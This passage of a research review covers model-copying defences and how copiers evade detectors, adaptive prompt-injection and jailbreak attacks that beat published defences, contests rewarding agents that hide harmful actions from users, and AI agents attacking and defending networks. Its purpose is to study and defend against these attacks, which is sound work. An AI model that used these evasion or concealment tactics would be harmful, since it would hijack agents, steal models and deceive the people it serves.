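The last row of the table is odd, though. Hiding the reasoning after the model has finished shouldn't affect the accuracy of the final answer, but accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The step that stripped the reasoning may also have lost or garbled many of the answers. If so, the experiment exaggerates both the harm to customers and the protection against copying, because the student was learning from bad answers. Jiang also notes that the student ended up worse at maths than before any copying. A real copier who tested the result would throw it away and keep the original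 student, so the defence can stop a copier from gaining anything but can't make the copier worse off.

Jiang tested one pair of related models, and his copier did not try to get round the defences. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests three newer defences against three copying methods, using 1,000 queries and Qwen models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters. The figures are the student models' average accuracy.

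| Defence | Fixed list of questions | Questions generated from templates and earlier replies | Fixed list, plus training to prefer the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Antidistillation sampling, which changes the teacher's choice of words | 56.8% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DOGe, which trains the teacher to give less instructive answers | 56.6% | 63.8% | 57.5% |
| Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each answer before release | 57.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% |

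The largest drop is 3.5 points, and in two of the nine combinations the student did slightly better with the defence than without it. A host can't choose which method its copiers use, so a defence that works against only one method offers little security.

### Spotting the copier

A host can instead leave its answers alone and watch the questions. Since single queries look innocent, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, examined them in batches of 1,500. Their detector turns each query into a point in a space where queries with similar meanings lie close together, then compares a new batch with a batch of known normal traffic:

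difference = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the normal batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the same mix of customers produced both batches, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. The host can set the threshold without examples of attacks, by comparing normal batches with one another and choosing a value that 95% of the resulting differences fall below.

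The detector flagged every batch made up entirely of a copier's queries, and only 0.3% of normal batches. It flagged 93.7% of batches when the copier sent a tenth of the queries, and 59% when the copier sent a twentieth, or 75 of the 1,500 queries in a batch.

Those are good figures, but even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them at a commercial service. A hypothetical service receiving 150 million queries a day would check 100,000 batches, and about 300 of those would be false alarms. If the host pooled all users' queries, a copier sending 10,000 would go unnoticed. If the host checked each account separately, the copier could spread the queries over seven accounts and keep each below the 1,500 needed to fill a batch.

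A patient copier can also undermine the detector by getting queries into the reference set, the traffic that the host treats as normal. When copiers' queries made up 5% of that set, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. The detector also caught almost none of the batches in which copiers' queries made up the same 5% share, because those batches resembled the reference set. The host can reduce the risk of this data poisoning by controlling which traffic goes into the set.

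Some ways of hiding an attempt to copy a model make the copy less accurate. In a test on film reviews, an attacker who chose queries that looked more like normal traffic lowered detection from 84% to 70% when the attacker's queries made up 5% of the batch, but the copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

The normal traffic in these experiments came mostly from narrow tasks, such as sorting news stories or film reviews, while many of the copiers sent text taken from Wikipedia. A general chatbot gets much more varied questions. The later benchmark tested the same detector on batches of 50 queries, with a copier who drew 80% of the questions from real chatbot conversations. The detector flagged none of that copier's 20 batches, but it flagged all 20 from a copier who generated questions from templates. The ordinary questions are a more likely reason for the misses than the small batches, because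 the earlier paper found pure attack traffic easy to detect even in batches of 100. Shuze Liu and Yushun Dong worked on both papers, and a poor result for their own detector is easier to believe than a good one would have been.

The benchmark had only four normal batches for measuring false alarms. An older detector, PRADA, flagged one of them, but with so few batches, that could easily be chance.

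A host that bans a suspicious account may cut off an honest customer. Wang and colleagues propose adding noise only to the scores that flagged accounts receive, so that a mistake lowers the quality of an honest customer's service without ending it. The host could then flag more accounts, since each mistake would do less harm. Their method suits services that return scores, such as image classifiers, better than chatbots that return only text.

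*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence meant to waste a suspect's queries. Some copying programs pick their next question by looking for unfamiliar names in the last answer. For each subject, Dai and Dong prepared 1,500 true but useless topics, including obsolete medical theories such as the four humours. When a session looks suspicious, the host adds a sentence to its answer that mentions one of these topics. If the program asks about it, the reply leads to three more.

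The experiments used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and gave the copier 500 queries. Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, the student agreed with the teacher 37.8% of the time with the trap and 44.0% without it. On one medical test, the trap lowered agreement from 62.3% to 54.1%. But when the copier split the queries over 20 sessions, the trap lowered agreement on the medical questions by only 1.1 points, because the host had to build up suspicion from scratch in each session. The trap also has almost no effect on a copier working from a prepared list of questions.

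The trap flagged none of 8,242 ordinary questions, but these came from standard tests, not customers' conversations. Its signals are long queries, words such as "define" and "explain", and sustained activity, which would also fit a medical student revising for an exam. Dai and Dong tested the trap on heavy but legitimate users and found that 95% of them scored 0.57 or less, just under the alarm threshold of 0.6. Customers above the threshold would face the mild penalty of getting some irrelevant sentences about medical history.

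### Proving it afterwards

A host that can't stop a copier may still want evidence for a lawsuit or a public accusation. One possible source is a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The host might use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two groups at each step and make the model slightly more likely to choose words from one of them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the words from the favored group. A student model trained on the marked text may learn the pattern too, in which case its own output would be evidence of copying.

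Tom Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), reported strong evidence of such inheritance in openly published students, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The benchmark results from Liu and colleagues are much less encouraging. They tested this method and two others on students trained with 1,000 answers, and compared each student with one trained on unmarked answers from the same teacher. The figures for Sander's method are p-values, the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the student had not inherited the mark.

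| Copying method | Student trained on unmarked answers | Student trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of questions | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Generated questions | 0.00000003 | 0.00000003 |
| Fixed list plus preference training | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The middle row is the most worrying because a student that had never seen a marked answer produced the same p-value as the marked student. A court shown only the marked student's p-value would think the case overwhelming. A host therefore needs a comparable unmarked student before it accuses anyone, and it can rarely have one because it doesn't know how a rival trained its model. The marked student may have failed to inherit the mark partly because the experiment used few answers. A real copier would collect many more, giving the mark more chances to pass on.

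A copier can try to remove a watermark by rewriting the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested this on a watermark whose signal was very faint even before rewriting. Translating the marked answers into French and back weakened the signal further and cut the student model's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%. Paraphrasing weakened the signal less and lowered accuracy by only two points.

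They also tested DuFFin, a method that needs no watermark. It counts how often a suspect model and the teacher give the same answers to the same questions. Three copies of a Qwen model agreed with their teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of 508 questions, while a smaller Qwen model that had not been trained on the teacher's answers agreed on 71%. When each copy was paired with each model that wasn't a copy, the copy had the higher agreement in only two of 12 pairs. Models from the same developer resemble each other even when neither is a copy, and that resemblance was stronger than any the copies had gained from their training.

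An after-the-fact check like DuFFin has little effect on customers because it changes no answers. Watermarks can do more harm. Dai and Dong found that one older watermark reduced accuracy for honest users by 4.8%, more than any other defence they compared. A false accusation would harm the accused developer far more than either method harms customers.

### Stopping copying or raising its price

None of these defences stops a determined copier, but they could still help by making copying more expensive, as Mozilla tried to do with attacks on its browser. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* argues that researchers should compare a copier's budget with the cost of the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model independently. On that view, a defence succeeds once copying costs more than that alternative.

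The paper applies this to antidistillation sampling, a defence that picks words that make an answer harder to learn from. It was originally reported to lower a student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by 20%. The new tests used the same 5,231 school maths problems with a more resourceful copier. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers, which takes no extra queries, recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the three weakest of five settings, sending twice as many queries and retrying wrong answers almost restored the student's full accuracy. On services that let a customer write the start of a reply, making every answer begin with "First" added about five more points. Anthropic has removed that option from its recent Claude models.

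When a defence degrades a model's answers, honest customers also have to ask again when it gets something wrong. A copier can therefore retry as often as honest customers do without looking suspicious. The number of retries that looks normal rises as the answers get worse.

Some invented prices illustrate how far this defence is from succeeding. At one cent per answer, 5,231 answers cost $52, or $209 if the defence forces a copier to send four times as many queries. Paying people $5 per solution to write the same number of worked solutions would cost about $26,000, so the defence would have to multiply the original cost of copying by 500 before hiring writers became cheaper. Good prompts can be harder to get than answers, which raises the true cost of copying, but a copier who hired writers would need the prompts too.

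In all these experiments, the student was a model that someone else had already trained. Distillation doesn't replace that earlier training, which can require a lot of computation. Training Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters took 30.8 million hours of processor time, according to Wang and colleagues. Distillation saves the copier work on the later stages, where developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

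A copier might also learn from a published model, which has none of these defences, so the host only has to protect what its own model does better. If that lead is small, a modest increase in the price of copying might be enough to send copiers to published models instead. But leading developers hope for a large lead, which would give copiers reason to pay many times the normal price and to open as many accounts as they need, as Anthropic and OpenAI say some already do.

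## Experiments on manipulated inputs and the defences against them

Several defences against copying looked effective until a copier sent more queries or cleaned up the answers. The same thing had already happened many times in research on adversarial examples, where one team would report that its defence stopped almost every existing attack and another would then beat it with an adaptive attack. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that a group of recent defences had hidden the gradients that attack programs relied on without making the classifiers much harder to fool. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke a newer group of defences in 2020.

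Few defences against manipulated inputs have withstood attack. Randomised smoothing has, because it comes with a proof. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) singles out a form of adversarial training in which the developer keeps generating new attacks against the model while training it, though this protects only against the kinds of attack used in training. Training on a list of attacks prepared beforehand failed quickly because attackers found others.

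Fixed lists cause the same problem in tests. A developer who tests a model on a list of old attacks mostly learns whether the model has memorised them. A longer list may not help much. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that a large collection of attacks may contain one attack repeated many times. Zorz also reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack.

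### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that people who design defences for language models have forgotten this lesson. They tried to break 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The team used four kinds of attack. The first uses the model's gradients to choose which words to change. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards an attacking model whenever its attempts come closer to working. In the third, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts from a growing pool. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition for $20,000 in prizes. The team ran only the attacks most likely to succeed against each defence.

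Attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Defences against jailbreaks failed about as badly as those against prompt injection.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings for a user. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out an instruction planted in the material it read. Two of the defences change only the prompt. *Spotlighting* adds markers that separate the user's words from other text, and *prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside material. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. The automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and the human competitors produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

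| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text comes from the user | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request at the end | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
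| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Keeping MELON's design secret from the attacker lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, but three in four attacks still worked.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, though it may do so partly by disrupting legitimate tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested it on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub from 65% to 30%, and on everyday errands from 40% to 5%. On the GitHub tasks, none of the fixed attacks got past PIGuard, but 11.7% of the generated ones did. Generated attacks aren't always stronger than fixed ones. On the same tasks, they succeeded slightly less often against an undefended agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

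Papers also still cite old figures after later work has disproved them. Meta SecAlign let through about 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate to 96%. A year later, *NOMOS* (2026), which proposes a different kind of defence, still cited the lower figure for Meta SecAlign.

### What it costs to break a defence

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets to test whether each defence could be broken at all. In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure, they found a sufficient budget, not the smallest sufficient one. Their search program used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its day, to rewrite attacks. The program had access to the agent's responses and, when a detector was in use, the detector's confidence.

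A criminal who plants text on a web page to catch strangers' agents gets much less feedback. They could practise on their own agent first, but would have to guess how the victims had set up theirs. Nasr and colleagues therefore still consider detectors worth having, since they stop some unsophisticated attacks. On a subset of tests that both the search program and human competitors attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the humans in all of them, although a test counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of people managed it.

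*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for $40,000 in prizes, which gives a rough idea of what such attacks cost. To win, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user.

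They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requirement that the model conceal the harmful action lowered these figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts but failed to conceal it in nearly half of those.

The prizes come to less than $5 per successful attack, which understates the true cost because most entrants worked for little or nothing. But even at 20 times that price, an attack would cost under $100, well within the $1,000 that RAND assumes for a hobbyist. Unlike a real attacker, the contestants saw the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit on how often a single attack would work. But the contestants couldn't continue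 an attack over several exchanges, as a real attacker sometimes could.

Skill mattered more than numbers. One person wrote the most widely successful family of attacks, a set of 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once such an attack has been written, others can easily copy it.

The contest partly revises what earlier research suggested about practising on open models. An attacker can practise cheaply on an open model if the target is weakly defended, but has to work on a strong model to beat one. The organisers tried the successful attacks on each model against the others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL, between 25% and 64% worked on other weakly defended models, but none worked on Opus 4.5. NIST, whose AI centre helped with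 the analysis, also highlights this pattern.

Few tests directly measure how much an attacker spends. One exception is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the research organisation FAR.AI ranks four leading models by how much it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably. Nothing comparable seems to exist for prompt injection, where developers usually report a success rate and perhaps the number of attempts.

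### Success rates in 2026

Developers publish such rates in a *system card*, a document that describes a new model's tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, gives unusually detailed results. In the tests shown in the table, the attacker got many attempts at each scenario, and Opus 5 could reason at length before acting. The safeguards are separate programs that inspect incoming text and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions.

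| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios beaten, no safeguards | Scenarios beaten, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

This is a large improvement on Claude Opus 4.8, released two months earlier. Without safeguards, attacks on that model succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browser attempts. The coding comparison may overstate the improvement, because the automated attacker Anthropic used on Opus 5 had learned its methods on earlier models. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often.

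The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on the zero in the last row, but also notes that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved. The zero is encouraging, but if attackers could succeed in 2% of all such scenarios, a test of 129 would still have about a 7% chance of including none of them. Ten attempts per scenario is also few compared with the thousands of agents that might read a single web page.

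Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks from a later round of Gray Swan's competition. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 2.0% chance with 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and its rivals' models as customers receive them, so any bias from safeguards would favour the rivals. But the attacks were a fixed list, chosen because they worked on many models, and nobody had adapted them to Opus 5.

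Some of Google's models were slightly ahead in independent results from late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from the chip maker Nvidia, was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

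Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and takes its attacks from the company's public competitions. Its results are therefore more trustworthy than a developer's score on a public list, though they still measure resistance to existing attacks. The gap between models is far too large to come from the choice of attacks alone. A firm that picks a weakly defended model for its agent gives up most of the protection that better training can provide.

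Other developers publish less than Anthropic. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared their documents in June 2026 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, based on known attacks in one setting, and that Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI later gave the model that score for resisting instructions hidden in outside material. If this is also one score against known attacks, it can't be compared with Anthropic's results for 200 attempts by an attacker that adapts.

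### From one attempt to many

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

Real attempts aren't independent, and Claude Opus 4.5's results show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

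| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The two columns are still close after ten attempts, but after 100 the attacker has succeeded far less often than if the attempts were independent. This is because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. The attacker succeeds early in the easy ones, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones.

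The results for Opus 5 are even more uneven. In the test with screen and mouse, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If the successes had been spread at random, attackers would have beaten about nine scenarios. In the coding test, attackers beat 13 of the 40 scenarios, but would have beaten about 27 if attempts had succeeded independently.

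Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attack always works on one of 100 kinds of task and never on the others. Its average success rate is 1%, and repeating it on a randomly chosen task doesn't raise that rate. But an attacker who discovers which task is vulnerable can succeed every time, so the unevenness protects users only while attackers can't find the vulnerable task. It also makes the average a poor guide for a company, whose own use of an agent may be the vulnerable one. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while an attacker who reached it through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt.

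Attackers also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more dangerous than earlier ones. In the public competition, successes on several models came more quickly after contestants had made between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found a method that others could reuse. Anthropic's simulated attackers, unlike real ones, could keep trying without any risk of detection.

With prompt injection, though, an attacker can spread the attempts across many victims. If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and the attack works on 0.2% of them, the attacker has compromised 20. Each of the other 9,980 users sees at most one failed attempt. The company that hosts the model is better placed to notice the pattern, provided the agents all use its service and it looks for the same text across customers' accounts.

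### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training won't be enough and that developers also need to restrict what their agents can do. One way to do this is David C's rule that an agent should lose privileges when it reads a stranger's text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a more elaborate design, called CaMeL, in 2025. They assumed that some injections would fool the model and designed CaMeL to prevent those injections from changing what the agent does.

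Suppose a user writes, "Send the plumber's latest invoice to my accountant." An ordinary agent would search the inbox, read the plumber's message and then decide what to do next, with any hostile text in that message in front of it. CaMeL works differently:

1. One language model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: search the inbox for the plumber's latest message, find the invoice in it, look up the accountant's address, and send the file there.
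2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs to make sense of a messy email, it passes the text to a second language model, which can't use any tools. This model can only return a piece of data, such as the name of the attached file.
3. The software labels every piece of data with its origin and with who may see it, and these labels follow the data through the program.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow the agent to send a file only to an address that the user typed or that comes from the user's contacts.
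5. If an action breaks the policy, the software stops it or asks the user.

If the plumber's message contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the first model never reads it. The second model reads it but can't send email, so at worst it returns the wrong file name. If the attacker did get a stranger's address into the program's data, the label would show that it came from an email, and the policy would block the outgoing message.

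*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with an ordinary sandbox, which either lets an agent send email or doesn't. If it does, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each message separately, based on where its contents and recipient came from. Unlike a detector, it doesn't have to recognise hostile text. It refuses a forbidden action every time, so an attacker who tries 1,000 times is no more likely to succeed than one who tries once.

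Debenedetti and colleagues reported that their agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL's protections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *NOMOS* notes that CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models, and that how many fewer tasks the agent completes depends on the model.

Other attacks remain possible. If a criminal has sent a false invoice in the plumber's name, CaMeL will forward it as the user asked. An agent can still produce a false summary of a web page, because a summary is data, and the user may believe it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python, such as error handling, make it hard to prove that no information leaks. Whether a program stops with an error may reveal something about the private data it was processing. Someone also has to write a policy for every tool the agent uses, and may get it wrong.

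Lighter designs keep the ordinary agent and add a check before each action. *LivePI* (2026) describes one that applies fixed rules based on the tool, the details of the request and whether the agent has already read untrusted material. An agent might be free to send email at the start of a session but need permission after opening a stranger's web page. The design also screens incoming prompts for suspicious phrases, which is the kind of filter David C distrusts, but the check on actions doesn't depend on it.

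Rules like these take work to write, so a system called Progent has a language model write and update them for each task. *NOMOS* reports that Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6% but lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks by 16.7 points. Attackers may also be able to manipulate the model that writes the rules. *NOMOS* instead turns a company's written policies into fixed checks that don't consult a model while the agent works.

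These tests may not measure the greatest drawback of a design like CaMeL. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that an agent which fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted loses the flexibility that makes agents useful. CaMeL can forward an invoice because the user's request already contains the whole plan. If the user writes, "Read my landlord's email and do whatever he needs", the agent can't know what to do until it has read the email, and the landlord's instructions arrive in the same form as an attacker's would.

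## Experiments with AI agents attacking and defending computer networks

AI developers and hosts run ordinary computer networks, and an intruder who reaches the right server can copy a model's weights or tamper with its training data without attacking the model itself. AI agents can now carry out much of such an intrusion on their own. Network owners can also use them to search for and repair the weaknesses that intruders exploit.

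Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between attacking and defending AI agents on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with deliberate flaws. Each team had one agent attacking the other team's machine and one protecting its own, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent started with the administrator's password, and the attacking agent had only a network address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, during which the platform repeatedly checked that each machine's services still worked.

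| What counts as success | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patching at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: patching a flaw and keeping the service fully up | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: all of that, with no intruder getting in | 7 | 15.2% |

On the first two rows, the defenders did almost twice as well as the attackers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). But their lead disappears if a defence must also keep the service running, which matters because a company gains little from a repair that takes its website down. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep their service fully up, often because the agent had also changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

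Neither of the stricter defence rates differs significantly from the attack rate. The true difference could be zero, but it could also be large, so the data don't establish near-parity, which Balassone and colleagues take this result as a sign of. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers'. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points, the size they observed, they would have needed about 150 team results instead of 46.

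The comparison also sets a higher standard for defenders than for attackers, who succeed by getting in, even if they take nothing. Only six teams captured the file that proved access to an ordinary user's account, and only one gained full control of a machine. If only full control counted as a successful attack, defenders would lead seven to one. Also, 33 of the 46 machines never had an intruder, though in many cases the attacking agent had failed to find a way in.

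Fifteen minutes is short for a multi-stage attack, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and wants defenders to adopt it. The contest is weak evidence about which side AI helps more, but it shows that the winner depends heavily on the definition of a successful defence.

### Attacks on undefended networks

Later tests measured only attack, on much larger targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over and would occupy a human expert for an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model,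 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in three. The newer Mythos also completed a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never managed. The rise from three in ten to six in ten on the network could be luck. The trend is clearer in AISI's shorter tasks, which it uses to measure the longest job, in human working time, that a model can do with 80% reliability. In February AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models then beat that trend.

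An attacker can also get further by using more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that progress grew with the logarithm of the computing power used. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly the same number of steps, so the last few steps require the most.

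AISI acknowledges that these networks are easier targets than a well-run company's. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The experiments therefore don't test the best argument for defenders in the case of weight theft, Bejtlich's point that an intruder has to stay hidden through every step. The Last Ones would give a watchful defender 32 chances to notice something. The results show what an agent can do to a weakly defended network, and AISI doesn't claim to know how it would do against a strongly defended one.

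### Would anyone notice?

The evidence on detection is mixed. When AISI let AI agents search a test copy of its own cloud system for mistakes, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, however, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran an automated attacker sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai, against eight machines protected by Microsoft's Defender XDR. In early trials, Defender locked user accounts, cut machines off from the network and stopped the attacker from stealing passwords, so several runs in a row produced almost no data.

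However, Defender reacted this strongly because alerts from earlier runs had piled up and marked the machines as high-risk. Prinos and Brush had to clear the alerts between runs to get any results. Defender would react less strongly to a thief attacking for the first time. Prinos and Brush also cite a test of 11 commercial products like Defender, most of which neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks.

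Even if a product raises an alert, someone has to pick it out from the false alarms. A four-year study that Prinos and Brush cite found that security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13 a day, came from real attacks. AI might do this sorting, but not yet reliably. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* describes a test in which models searched records of 105 attack techniques for signs of the attacker. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 46%, and every model missed whole categories of attack. Simbian, a security vendor, designed the test and set its pass mark of 50%.

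### Adding an AI defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a defending agent. The research team, which overlaps with the one behind the contest, ran the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, against the same networks with and without a defender. The defender in the table below also used Opus 4.6 and had administrator access to the whole network.

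| Network | Attacker alone | Attacker against the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All 6 target files in an hour | None in an hour |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 target files in an hour | None in an hour |
| A company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours | 6 of 13 machines in 12 hours |
| Two linked organisations | All 15 machines in about 48 hours | None in 7 hours |

The defender won three times out of four, but in the network of 30 machines it won by setting firewalls to refuse all traffic, which made every server unreachable. This would count as a failed defence under the contest's stricter definitions.

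The result for the two organisations is also less impressive than it looks. Without a defender, the attacker needed five sessions to take over that network, and it had taken only three machines in sessions of four and ten hours. The session against the defender ended after seven hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried a smaller model as the defender, and the attacker again took nothing, even though this defender had put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, both in place from the start, had stopped the attacker. The Opus defender did contribute more, since it detected the attack within 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later.

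In the company network, the defender changed every user's password but left the factory password on the system that monitored the network. The attacker logged in to that system and read the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands. Even so, the attack took three times as long and captured fewer machines. In this network, the smaller model noticed the attacker about ten times sooner than Opus had, but it later locked itself out of its own computer, and the attacker captured 11 machines, as before.

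Defending only part of a network did little to protect it. When an Opus agent defended just one machine, the attacker still took four of six target files on the small network and between 18 and 21 of 30 on the larger one, mostly by going through an identical neighboring machine. Attackers can likewise go around the half-built wall in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example. Defending every machine cost only $2.81 on the small network and $1.31 on the larger one, because one agent could change the settings on all of them.

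These results come from very few runs, and the defender had advantages. It received a map of the network and all the passwords. In the tests on the company and the two linked organisations, it also started 30 minutes before the attacker. A real company knows its own network but may not know in advance that an attack is coming. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a capable defending agent slows an attacker down. It doesn't show that AI helps defenders more than attackers, because nobody varied the strength of both sides together.

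### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

AI is already good at finding flaws in software when it can read the code. In a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It also found some that nobody had planted.

A correct repair is harder because it has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working. In the Hack The Box contest, only 11 of the 25 teams that patched something (44%) also kept the service fully up. Those agents had limited time and used a 2025 model, so agents with a current model and more time should do better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, in which the repairing agent receives the program's source code and a report of a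 successful attack, locates the fault, writes a patch, and tests whether the patch has broken anything. In *RvB* (2026), attacking and repairing agents take turns, so the attacker can look for another way in after each repair. The paper objects that researchers test most repair tools on fixed sets of problems, with no attacker responding to the patch.

The owners of a system can sometimes fix its flaws soon after finding them. In a two-week trial, AISI used AI models to help find and fix several real problems in its test system. This is consistent with Project Glasswing, where companies repaired their own code much faster than volunteers repaired shared software. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of similar work, cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily carry over to real systems.

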